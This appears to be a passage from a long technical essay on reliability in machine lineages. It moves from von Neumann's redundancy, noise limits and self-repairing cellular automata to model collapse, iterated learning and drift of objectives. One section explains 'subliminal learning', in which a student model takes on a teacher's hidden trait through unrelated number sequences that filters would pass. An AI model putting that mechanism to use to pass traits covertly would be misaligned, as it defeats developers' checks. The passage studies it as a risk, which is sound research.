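A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every 5 microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to average eight hours between errors. Adding 25 per cent more lines to each bundle would make it 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann estimated that even a network the size of a human brain would need only about 28,000 lines per bundle to limit serious errors to one in 10,000 years. Using bundles of N lines multiplies the number of gates by 3N, which he considered impractical with the parts of his day, but that factor barely depends on the length of the calculation.

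### The most noise any design can tolerate

The limits of 0.73 and 1.07 per cent belong to particular constructions, and a better design might tolerate more. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for *formulas*, which are circuits without feedback in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. If the gates have k inputs and k is odd, formulas can compute every yes-or-no function reliably when e is below

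1/2 − 2^(k−2)/(kC)

and not otherwise. Here C is the number of ways to choose (k − 1)/2 things from k − 1. For three inputs the limit is 1/6, which Hajek and Weller had already proved in 1991. For five inputs it is 23.3 per cent and for seven 27.1 per cent. It approaches one half as k grows, but a seven-input gate has more parts that can fail than a three-input one, so its e will probably be higher too.

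The proof uses the one-bit memory again. If a function depends on enough inputs, at least one of them must pass through many gates to reach the output, so the circuit has to store that input for many steps. Evans and Schulman show that once e reaches the limit, no k-input gate can make up for the noise it adds, and the stored value eventually becomes random. Below the limit, repeated majority votes can preserve it.

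"Reliably" here means only that the output is right more than half the time, by a fixed margin that is the same for every function. At an e of 0.16, just inside the limit for three inputs, the signal is still wrong 38 per cent of the time after repeated voting, so a replicator should operate far below the limit.

For circuits in which a gate's output can feed several others, the limit is known less precisely. An earlier result by the same two researchers rules out reliable computation with three-input gates when e is 21.1 per cent or more, which leaves the range between 16.7 and 21.1 per cent unresolved.

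### A grid that repairs itself

A circuit of this kind runs through its steps once, but a lineage has to preserve its blueprint for as long as it lasts. Gács points out in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that occasionally comparing two computers doesn't help, because both will probably have gone wrong between comparisons, so every part has to correct itself all the time.

A *cellular automaton* can repair errors even when its own cells are unreliable. It is a row or grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly sets its own state by applying the same rule to the states around it. Suppose every cell in a grid should hold a 1, and errors turn some of them to 0. The obvious rule is for each cell to take the majority among itself and its four nearest neighbours. This corrects a single wrong cell but not a square block of them, because even a corner cell of the block has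 two wrong neighbours, so three of the five votes, including its own, are for 0.

In the 1970s the mathematician Andrei Toom found rules without this weakness. In one of them, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the north-eastern corner of a block of wrong cells has two correct neighbours, which outvote it. Once it is corrected, the cells to its west and south are outvoted in the same way, and the correction spreads until the block is gone. A 10 by 10 block disappears in 19 steps if no new errors occur.

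*Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2025) restates Toom's general theorem, which covers *monotone* rules, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. If such a rule clears every finite block of 0s in finite time, an infinite grid of 1s stays almost entirely correct forever, provided the error rate is low enough. If there is even one finite block that the rule never clears, any error rate above zero eventually destroys all the 1s.

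Swart and colleagues prove that the grid keeps its memory at error rates up to one in 12,000 per cell per step. Their earlier proof reached only about one in 10 billion. In their simulations the limit is about 5.3 per cent, more than 600 times the proven value, so the proven limit is probably far too low. They got the simulated figure by measuring how fast the edges between right and wrong regions move. Watching whether a grid survives tends to overestimate the limit, because a grid that will eventually fail can appear stable for a long time.

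A real grid is finite, so enough cells will eventually fail together to erase the bit. But the storage time under Toom's rule grows exponentially with the width of the grid, so a modest increase in width makes the bit last much longer.

Toom's grid only stores information. To make it compute as well, a designer can replace each cell of a one-dimensional computer with a sheet of identical cells, apply Toom's rule within each sheet and then apply the computer's own rule from sheet to sheet. Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, calls this the simplest design for reliable computation proposed by that time. He also explains that it can't grow indefinitely, because correcting an error destroys information, which releases heat, and the cells deep inside a large three-dimensional block can't get rid of that heat.

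### Repairing the organisation that does the repair

Repair is much harder in a single row of cells. If each cell takes the majority among itself and its two neighbours, two adjacent wrong cells keep each other wrong. At an error rate of p, such a pair appears at a given place about once in 1/p² steps, or once in a million steps if p is 0.001, and the row gradually fills with them. At the edge of a long wrong stretch, a cell has no local information that shows which side is wrong. Many researchers suspected that no uniform row of noisy cells could store information forever.

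Gács proved them wrong in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata* (1986) by organizing cells into a hierarchy. Groups of cells form colonies that each act as one larger, more reliable cell, these larger cells form colonies of their own, and so on. In his later construction, damage at one level requires at least two separate bursts of damage close together at the level below, so the error rate is roughly squared at each level. This is again the recursion f(e) = ce², so an error rate that starts below 1/c shrinks by a larger factor at each level.

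Von Neumann's circuits relied on intricate wiring that he had to assume was free of errors. In Gács's row, the division into colonies exists only in the states of the cells, so errors can damage it like any other information, and it has to be "under repair all the time". A burst of errors might wipe out two neighbouring colonies and put a new one in the middle of the gap. The new colony would be consistent inside, and the cells at its edges could not detect whether they belonged to a legitimate colony. Gács compares such damage to viruses and cancer. Under his rules, cells that conflict with their neighbours go blank, colonies next to the blank space can then grow into it, and incomplete colonies eliminate themselves.

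In the later version, the cells need not update at the same time, and a row that stores one bit can start with every cell in the same state and still develop its hierarchy. In *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton*, Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami (2024) connect Gács's automaton with von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, because the row keeps regenerating itself by simulating itself. Gács proves that the row tolerates some error rate above zero, possibly extremely small, so their description of it as stable against any amount of noise overstates the result.

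The regress ends here because the colonies repair everything except the rule each cell follows, and by assumption no error can change that rule. Gács suggests thinking of the cells as a "computing crystal" whose rule is a law of physics. The rule is a reference outside the lineage, like the wavelength of light used to check the lathes.

The theorems on reliable computation with unreliable parts cover only temporary faults, but a self-replicating machine can also have permanent ones, because its predecessor may have built its hardware incorrectly. A voting gate with crossed wires, for example, will keep giving wrong answers. Gács said in the 1980s that nobody had studied permanent faults in the same generality, though he expected many of the techniques to carry over. Replication removes many building errors, including crossed wires, because the next generation builds its gates from the blueprint.

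### Faults that reach every copy

All these results require faults to be independent, or nearly so. Gács allows some dependence, but the probability that any given set of m errors all occur must be at most p^m. If p is 0.001, the probability that ten given cells fail together must be at most 10^−30. A power surge that struck all ten once in a million steps would exceed this limit by a factor of 10^24.

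A rare shared fault limits voting just as it limits the protection that backup copies give. Suppose each copy of a machine gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time on its own, and the votes go to a perfect counter. Now add one chance in 1,000 of a fault that makes every copy wrong at once:

| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent faults only | Wrong majority, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
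| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 0.100% |

Going from three copies to nine makes independent failures about 24,000 times rarer, but cuts total failures by less than a quarter. After that, the only way to improve is to reduce the faults the copies share, for instance by giving some of them a different design or a separate power supply. Copies of one AI system that vote also share faults, because they share their training.

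Faults that strike a whole bundle at once do the most harm in very reliable systems. The computer with 2,500 tubes performs about 1.4 × 10^13 operations in eight hours, and bundles of 14,000 lines hold it to about one error in that time. If each operation also had a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a fault, the machine would make about 14 more errors in the same eight hours, and adding lines to the bundles would not prevent them.

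Von Neumann called his assumptions unrealistic. Failure rates may differ between gates and may depend on each gate's inputs, history and surroundings. Gates made by the same worn machine could also fail on the same inputs.

### A majority that starts out wrong

Voting restores whatever most of the copies already hold. The function f is symmetric between right and wrong, so if 70 per cent of the inputs are wrong and e is 0.08, the error rate rises to 73.9 per cent, then 77.8, and eventually settles at 89.3. Toom's rule likewise preserves a grid of wrong cells as well as it preserves a grid of right ones.

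This makes a shared fault much worse in a memory than in a single calculation, where it spoils only one answer. Once a shared fault flips most of the copies in a memory, every later vote preserves the new value unless another shared fault changes it back. The memory then behaves like the unrepaired one-bit memory, with the shared fault rate in place of e. If the shared fault occurs once in 1,000 generations on average, 0.998^1,000, or 13.5 per cent, of the original discrimination remains after 1,000 generations. Repair makes the memory last longer, because the shared fault is rarer than the ordinary ones, but the memory still decays.

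The machines could reverse such a flip by consulting a copy of the blueprint kept out of the voting, if the fault had not reached that copy too. They would also need a rule for when to trust one stored copy over a thousand working ones.

### Signals with no agreed answer

Voting also requires that the correct answer be the same for every copy. This is true of a blueprint, where every copy should have the same symbol in the same place, but less clear for a measurement, which can take any value. Von Neumann considered representing a continuous quantity by the share of active lines in a bundle. With 20,000 lines, a single operation would add noise of about 1 per cent, and after a moderate number of operations the values would look like random numbers. A restoring stage can't remove this noise because the signal, like a speech wave on a telephone line, has no standard values to which it can be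 restored. Pulling every signal to one level would remove the message along with the noise.

Even a unanimous vote among the copies can be wrong if none of them has the information needed to decide correctly, such as the purpose of a feature of the design.

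## Errors in learning from a predecessor

A machine that copies its predecessor's blueprint receives every symbol, including those whose purpose nobody remembers, but one that learns from its predecessor's behaviour sees only a limited number of examples and has to guess what the predecessor would have done in every other case. Its guesses can be wrong because the examples are untypical or because it fills the gaps between them with its own assumptions.

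AI models learn from predecessors when developers train them on text or images that earlier models produced. Some developers do this deliberately because generated data are cheap. Others do it unknowingly because a growing share of the data they collect from the internet comes from models.

### Fitting a bell curve over and over

In one example, each generation's learner assumes that its data follow a bell curve, so it has only a mean and a variance to learn. It receives M values drawn from its predecessor's curve and calculates their mean and variance. It then draws M new values from the curve with that mean and variance, and passes only those to the next learner.

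The calculated variance tends to be too small, because any M values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the learner adds up the squared distances from that mean and divides by M, the expected variance after n generations is the original variance times

(1 − 1/M)^n

With M = 100, it shrinks by 1 per cent per generation and halves in about 69 generations.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each new mean misses the last one by a random amount, whose variance is the current variance of the curve divided by M. Nothing pulls the mean back, so these amounts add up as in drift without repair, but they get smaller as the curve narrows. If the original variance is 1, the variance of the total shift is

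(1/M) × (1 + (1 − 1/M) + (1 − 1/M)² + …) = 1

whatever the value of M. The chain ends up producing a single value over and over, and that value typically lies about one original standard deviation from the original mean. A larger sample delays this outcome but doesn't change it.

Statisticians correct the shrinkage by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, which keeps the expected variance constant. Yet Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance of a chain still falls to zero with probability 1, because the changes multiply. If each generation multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability, the average factor would be 1, but one rise and one fall would leave 0.75 of the original variance. A few chains with very large variance keep the average constant while nearly all the others shrink. *A Probabilistic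 Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the same process as a random walk, in which a chain loses diversity with high probability but in rare cases ends with more than the real data had. With M = 100, the variance of a typical chain halves in about 68 generations with the correction and in about 34 without it.

The time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to M, the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, a typical chain would need about 690,000 generations to lose half its variance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time when samples are large and the learner's estimates are close to the best possible.

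### Rare words disappear first

Rare items are more likely than common ones to be lost by chance. Suppose each generation counts the words in a text and then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random in those proportions. A word that occurs once in the old text will occur once in the new one on average, but it has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring at all, in which case no later generation can recover it.

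Galton's surnames behave in the same way when each man has one son on average. Each occurrence of a word leaves an average of one successor, so every word eventually dies out except one, which fills the whole text. The time this takes depends on how often the word occurred at the start, and hardly at all on the length of the text. The formula that Suresh and colleagues derive gives these chances of survival:

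| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 10 generations | Still present after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |

The formula was compared with chains of simple language models that were trained on Wikipedia text and produced a million words per generation. It also fitted models that count sequences of words, although the proof covers only single words.

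A language with few speakers online, like a rare word, appears infrequently in the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument by Jarvis and colleagues that such languages, and marginalised communities, may suffer from collapse earlier and more severely than others because the data covers them thinly.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named the process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), after first describing it in a preprint the year before. They distinguish *early* model collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from *late* model collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies very little.

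They trace it to three sources of error. The first is the finite sample, the only source in the word-counting example. The second is a model too simple to represent the data, as when a learner fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The third is the learning procedure, which may favour some solutions over others however much data it has. For example, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, the standard measures of error that developers train models to reduce push models towards average values and smooth out sharp variations.

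To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works.) This cut its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. For every stretch of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the articles, the model then predicted the next 64. The team trained the next generation of the model on those predictions and repeated the procedure.

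Later generations predicted real text less well, but the decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles. Later models generated more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Perpendicular Revival architecture. Its first successor wrote about St. Peter's Basilica "in Buenos Aires", and by the fifth generation the subject was something translated into more than 100 languages.

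Chance alone can't explain such quick changes. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, and this directly narrows the output. As with the shaft gauges, a small bias soon outweighs the noise. Suppose each generation in the bell-curve chain draws its samples from a curve whose standard deviation is 5 per cent smaller than that of the curve it fitted. The variance then falls by almost 10 per cent per generation and halves in seven generations, even with unlimited samples.

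*ForTIFAI* (2025) demonstrates this with bell curves fitted to 10,000 samples per generation. Their variance collapses rapidly under biased sampling. The paper's remedy is to ignore training examples to which the model already assigns a high probability, which widens the curve again. A well-chosen probability cut-off delays the collapse substantially, but one that is too low can make the variance grow without limit.

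### Keeping the original data

In all these chains, each generation's data replace the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. For each generation they trained a fresh model, in one series on the newest stories alone and in the other on those stories plus all the earlier ones.

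With replacement, the models' error on real stories rose from generation to generation at every model size, and it rose faster when the team set the models to favour probable words more strongly. By the eighth generation, a 125-million-parameter model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, the error stayed the same or fell.

Their mathematical explanation uses a model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount to the expected squared error. When data accumulate, the nth generation's noise enters through only one batch in n. It therefore shifts the fit by about 1/n of the usual amount and adds about 1/n² to the squared error. This is the distinction that decided whether a lineage could last for ever: the sum of 1/n² is finite, at about 1.64, while the sum of 1/n grows without limit. The latter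 applies if developers discard the old data but make the nth generated set n times as large as the first. Relative to the error of the first model, the results are roughly:

| Generation | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | at most 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | at most 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | at most 1.64 |

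The team also tested the middle case with language models. Larger generated datasets slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so the benefit of accumulation doesn't come from the amount of data alone.

Accumulation also worked for a model that predicts the shapes of drug molecules, over eight generations. It worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces, whose error still rose slowly. The faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories. In an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues, which used a different type of image model and much less data, quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention this experiment but don't explain the discrepancy.

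If developers keep all earlier data, each generation takes more compute to train than the last. They can avoid this by training on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the error still levelled off with this method.

### Limiting the share of generated data

In a growing pile, the original data make up an ever smaller share. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, asked what happens if the share stays fixed. In their scheme, developers keep the original data, discard the previous generation's output, and add λ newly generated examples for every real one. They prove that a model that starts close enough to the best possible one will return to it if

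λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the output of the best model of that type. The number α is how sharply the fit worsens as the model's parameters move slightly away from their best values, and L is how quickly that sharpness varies from one example to another.

If the best model reproduces the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition is λ < 1/2, so generated examples must make up less than a third of the training set. If Lε/α is 1, λ must be below 1/4, and generated examples must make up less than a fifth. The proof works by showing that the slope at the fixed point is below one. When ε is zero, the fraction of a small deviation that survives each generation is at most λ/(1 − λ), which equals 1/3 when λ is 1/4 and 1 when λ is 1/2.

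The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as Bertrand and colleagues point out. The bell curve is an example. Each new mean is an average of real and generated values, so the real data act as repair, removing a fraction of the inherited deviation equal to their share of the sample. If each generation fits the same ten real values together with 90 newly generated ones, λ is 9, far above the limit, yet the variance settles at about 95 per cent of that of the real values. However, the chain hovers around the mean of the ten real values, which is typically about 0.3 standard deviations from the true mean.

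In experiments with images, every chain trained only on generated data degraded. With one widely used type of image generator, chains trained on 50,000 small photographs stayed stable even with as many generated images as real ones. With the same generator, chains trained on 70,000 images of faces were stable only when λ was below 0.5.

### How serious is it?

Researchers still disagree about whether mixing in real data is enough. Bertrand and colleagues argue that a fixed set of real data is sufficient, while Alemohammad and colleagues had concluded from experiments that models need fresh real data in every generation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* contrasts the stability results with a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real data is mixed in.

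Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that grows without limit. By that standard, a model whose error levels off at 1.64 times its original value has not collapsed, although it is worse than one trained on real data alone. A developer choosing data for one new model might well consider that a failure. For a lineage of many generations, it matters more whether the error keeps growing.

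*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes the loss of variance as inevitable when generated data replace all the training data in each generation, regardless of the model's size. But developers have little reason to throw away their real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the training sets of Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, presumably with old and new text together. Late collapse therefore seems unlikely for models trained this way. Early collapse is a more realistic worry, because a model can lose rare material while its average error hardly changes, as the example of the missing glasses suggests. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* proposes choosing training images to preserve their variety and reports that this improves image generators.

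### Checking against an outside verifier

Developers also usually filter generated data, and may have people or another model reject the bad examples. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects a chain in which each generation trains only on examples the verifier accepted.

In their mathematical model, the data again follow a straight-line relationship. The verifier has its own estimate of that relationship and accepts examples that lie close enough to it. Filtering reduces the random part of the next model's error, because it removes examples that chance has pushed far away, but it also adds a bias towards the verifier's estimate. If the first model had few real examples and the verifier is fairly accurate, the reduction outweighs the added bias and the model improves.

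Over many rounds, the verifier's bias comes to matter more than the noise. Each round removes a fraction of the distance between the model and the verifier's estimate. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise also shrinks toward zero, and the model converges on that estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up, just as stronger repair doesn't correct for an inaccurate gauge. With an unbiased verifier, the model keeps approaching the truth. With a slightly biased one, it improves and then levels off or gets worse again, and with a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it began.

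A 60-round simulation confirmed that a biased verifier leads the model to the wrong answer. Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10 per cent of the generated pictures. The best result scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. With verifiers trained on fewer real pictures, image quality plateaued earlier or declined, and without a verifier it degraded badly.

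They also fine-tuned a language model with 135 million parameters to summarise news. In each of 15 rounds, it trained on the 12.5 per cent of its own summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off. When it trained on its own summaries without this filter, its scores fluctuated around the starting value over the 15 rounds.

These verifiers worked because they had information that the chain lacked. The strongest digit verifier was trained on 60,000 real pictures, and the summary verifier had human summaries for comparison. Verification is therefore another way to bring real data into every generation. A verifier trained only on the same 500 pictures would have had much less information to add.

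A filter can also reduce variety by itself. Yi and colleagues suspect that their digit verifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to draw. They also cite theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues, in which a chain that keeps the outputs people prefer converges on those with the highest rating and loses the rest.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

The mean of the bell curve could end up anywhere because the learner had no expectation about where it should be. Most learners do have expectations, and those give the drift a direction. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where the drift leads in *iterated learning*, a chain in which each learner learns from someone who learned in the same way. The term comes from earlier research on how languages evolve.

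Griffiths and Kalish modeled a chain of Bayesian learners. Each learner starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible languages, and updates it with the sentences it hears. It then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner picks a given language converges to that language's probability in the prior, whatever language the chain started with.

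Suppose a language puts adjectives either before or after nouns, and its speakers keep to their order 90 per cent of the time. Every learner gives the adjective-first order a prior probability of 80 per cent and hears a single phrase. A phrase with the adjective first raises that probability to 97 per cent, and one with the adjective last lowers it to 31 per cent. The learner then adopts the adjective-first order with the resulting probability. Averaged over the phrases a learner might hear, the chance of adopting that order is 91 per cent for the pupil of an adjective-first speaker and 37 per cent for the pupil of an adjective-last speaker. In a chain that starts with an adjective-last speaker, the probability that the current speaker puts adjectives first is 37 per cent after one generation, 57 after two and 68 after three. It approaches 80 per cent, where switches in the two directions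 balance.

Giving each learner more evidence slows the process but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner hears ten phrases instead of one, the probability takes about 290 generations to cover half the distance to 80 per cent, so a lineage far from its prior can look stable for a long time.

The exact match with the prior depends on learners picking each language with the probability they assign to it. If each learner instead adopts the likelier order, a prior of 80 per cent leads to an even split between the two orders, because every learner follows the phrase it heard. A prior of 95 per cent makes the adjective-first order universal, because no single phrase can outweigh it.

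Experiments with people support the general result. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship a chain started with, people were passing on an upward-sloping straight line within one to four generations. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports that chains of adults gradually eliminated unpredictable variation from an artificial language, although each person had only a weak tendency to do so.

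If learners share a prior that doesn't fit the facts, they share the resulting mistake, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The correction has to come from outside, as it did with generated data. In experiments by Kirby and colleagues, which *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* also cites, chains in which people only had to learn the language produced degenerate languages. When people also had to use the language to communicate, failed communication exposed losses that learning alone would have allowed. The language stayed expressive and became systematic, with parts of words that stood for parts of meanings.

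Another remedy is to teach each generation slightly more than the last. Chazelle and Wang (2016) show in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* that slowly lengthening the training can preserve the original language indefinitely. In the word-order example, the pupil of an adjective-first speaker has a 9 per cent chance of switching word order after one phrase and about a 0.05 per cent chance after ten. Because the chance falls so steeply, the amount of teaching, like the number of backup copies, needs to grow only with the logarithm of time to keep the sum of the chances over all generations finite.

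### Chains of language models

A language model's prior is what it tends to produce when the evidence leaves room for choice. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) measures this prior through iterated learning. The model's answers become the examples in its next prompt, and this repeats until the answers reflect the prior instead of the starting examples.

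*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studied chains of language models in which each model rewrites a text and passes it to the next. It tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was at each step. Biases too small to notice in a single output added up along the chain and drew the texts towards particular values, called *attractors*. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. If each retelling moved a text a fifth of the remaining distance towards the attractor, ten retellings would erase 89 per cent of the original difference.

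*Searching for Structure* (2024) ran the artificial-language experiment with language models. The languages had words for 27 scenes, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Pairs of models had already made random vocabularies more structured by using them to communicate. The experiment then ran six chains of eight generations, in which each generation learned only part of the previous one's language and had to work out the rest.

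In one vocabulary from the paper, words for one, two and three objects mostly end in *-su*, *-pepi* and *-pitite*, so a learner can guess words it has never seen. But the language has become easier to learn partly because it has lost a distinction between colours. For example, *ginupepi* means two objects of the second shape whether they are orange, blue or green.

Neither experiment changed the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each chain had a fixed prior to return to. Retraining can change the prior too. If developers start every generation from the same original model, as Shumailov and colleagues did, the prior remains a fixed reference outside the chain. If they start each generation from its predecessor's weights, it also inherits its predecessor's prior, which can drift like the copied steel gauges.

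### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Learners can lose things that their examples fail to convey, and they can also pick up things that the examples don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported the second effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt gives one language model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing the number sequence "845, 778, 982". Researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on these numbers. The student sometimes acquires the trait even though the numbers contain no reference to it. It may name cats when asked for its favourite animal, and it may also start producing remarks like "Purrfect!"

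A student model can move towards its teacher even when it trains on inputs unrelated to the way the teacher is unusual. This is easier to see if the two began as the same model. Suppose that model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and let δ be the teacher's weights minus the student's. On an input x, their outputs differ by δ·x. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a multiple of (δ·x)x. The part of this change that points along δ is proportional to (δ·x)², which is never negative. Training on any input therefore either moves the student towards the teacher along δ or leaves it where it was in that direction. Some traits may still not carry over, because the same step also moves the weights in other directions.

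The argument fails if the two models started with different weights, and Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. But a developer often builds a successor on the same base model as its predecessor.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims that the effect is much narrower in scope. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If the effect depends on this method, developers could avoid it by training all the weights. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the 2026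 work focuses on models with public weights and cannot directly establish what caused the effect in the GPT models.

Filtering is a poor defence where the effect occurs. A verifier that rejects every mention of cats will accept the number sequences, because they contain none. A developer has to test the student itself to find out whether it has picked up the trait.

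## When the objective itself drifts

A language model that picks up a strong preference for cats from number sequences its teacher model generated may still write good code and be used to train the next model. Its abilities are intact, but it uses them a little differently.

An *objective* is what a machine's choices tend to bring about. Successors inherit it like any other property, but its defects are harder to see. A successor that inherits a badly made arm builds badly, so it fails an inspection or leaves no working successors, but one that inherits a changed objective may build as well as ever, and then nothing removes it. A related problem in machine learning is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained model pursues an unintended goal when it meets new conditions. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that such a model stays competent, whereas models that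 fail to generalise in other ways act at random or break down.

### Changes that selection can't see

Geneticists have long studied neutral changes, which are inherited changes that make no difference to reproduction. In 1968 Motoo Kimura estimated how fast mammalian DNA changes and got a far higher rate than J. B. S. Haldane's earlier figure of about one substitution every 300 generations. Haldane had reasoned that a population loses members each time selection replaces one variant with another. As Dietrich and Aronson recount, Kimura argued that mammals couldn't sustain such losses at the rate he had calculated, so most of the changes had to be neutral.

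Suppose a population stays at 1,000 machines, and each new machine has one chance in 10,000 of a neutral change to its objective. A new change then appears about once in ten generations. Eventually, all the machines in the population will descend from just one of today's machines, and a neutral change doesn't affect which one. Each change therefore has one chance in 1,000 of spreading to the whole population, so a change that will do so appears about once in 10,000 generations.

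A million machines would produce 1,000 times as many neutral changes as a thousand machines, but each would have a thousandth of the chance of spreading, so the same number would spread in a given time. Macmillan's *Much of evolution is neutral* derives the same result for genes. Extra machines protect a population against dying out, but they don't slow neutral changes to its objective.

*The neutral theory of molecular evolution* notes that slightly harmful changes can also spread through a small population by chance. In a population with an effective size of 100, a changed objective that reduces a machine's number of successors by 0.1 per cent is below the drift barrier, so it spreads or disappears mostly by chance, much as a neutral change would.

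Builders can select against an otherwise neutral change by testing for it and scrapping the machines that have it. This works only for the parts of the objective that they test.

### Visible and hidden components

Suppose the builders of a pump-making machine care about how much water its pumps deliver and how much they leave in the river during a drought. They measure the first in every generation but have never seen the second, because no drought has occurred during testing. We describe each component of the objective by its distance from its original value. Every generation adds an independent random error to each component, with a standard deviation of one step. Repair removes a tenth of the deviation in the visible component (r = 0.1) and none in the hidden one (r = 0).

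As in the earlier examples of drift, the spread of the visible component settles at about 2.3 steps, while the spread of the hidden component reaches 10 steps after 100 generations and keeps growing. Measuring the pumps more carefully would reduce the visible spread but not the hidden one.

Real objectives probably have many hidden components. The variances of k components add, so the typical distance from the original objective after n generations is √(kn) steps. For 25 hidden components and 100 generations, that is 50 steps. If the builders repaired 24 of the 25 at r = 0.1, the typical distance would fall to 15. After 10,000 generations, it would be about 101 steps with these repairs and 500 without them, and nearly all of the 101 would come from the one component the builders had missed.

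These figures assume that errors in different components are independent. If one fault shifts both the pumps and the drought behaviour, the change in the pumps is a warning sign that the behaviour may have changed too. But a builder who adjusts the pumps without looking for the cause removes that sign and leaves the hidden shift in behaviour in place.

### How long it takes to cross a limit

Suppose a deviation of more than 10 steps in either direction is unacceptable. Without repair, the average squared deviation grows by one each generation, so we might expect a crossing after 10², or 100, generations. With normally distributed errors the average is about 110, because the last step usually overshoots the limit a little. Repair changes this time enormously once it is strong enough:

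| Deviation removed per generation | Spread at which it settles | Average generations to cross 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps growing | 110 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 170 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 500 million |

Repair of 1 per cent keeps the spread from growing indefinitely, but it barely delays crossing the limit, because the limit is only 1.4 times the spread. At 10 per cent the limit is 4.4 times the spread, and crossing it takes a long run of errors in the same direction to overcome the repair.

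A theorem in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (2012) explains the steep increase. When the noise is small compared with the limit, the logarithm of the average crossing time is close to the square of the limit divided by twice the settled variance. Doubling the limit therefore roughly quadruples the logarithm. Raising the limit to 20 steps would increase the average time from 110 to about 420 generations without repair, and from 115,000 to about 4 × 10¹⁷ with r = 0.1.

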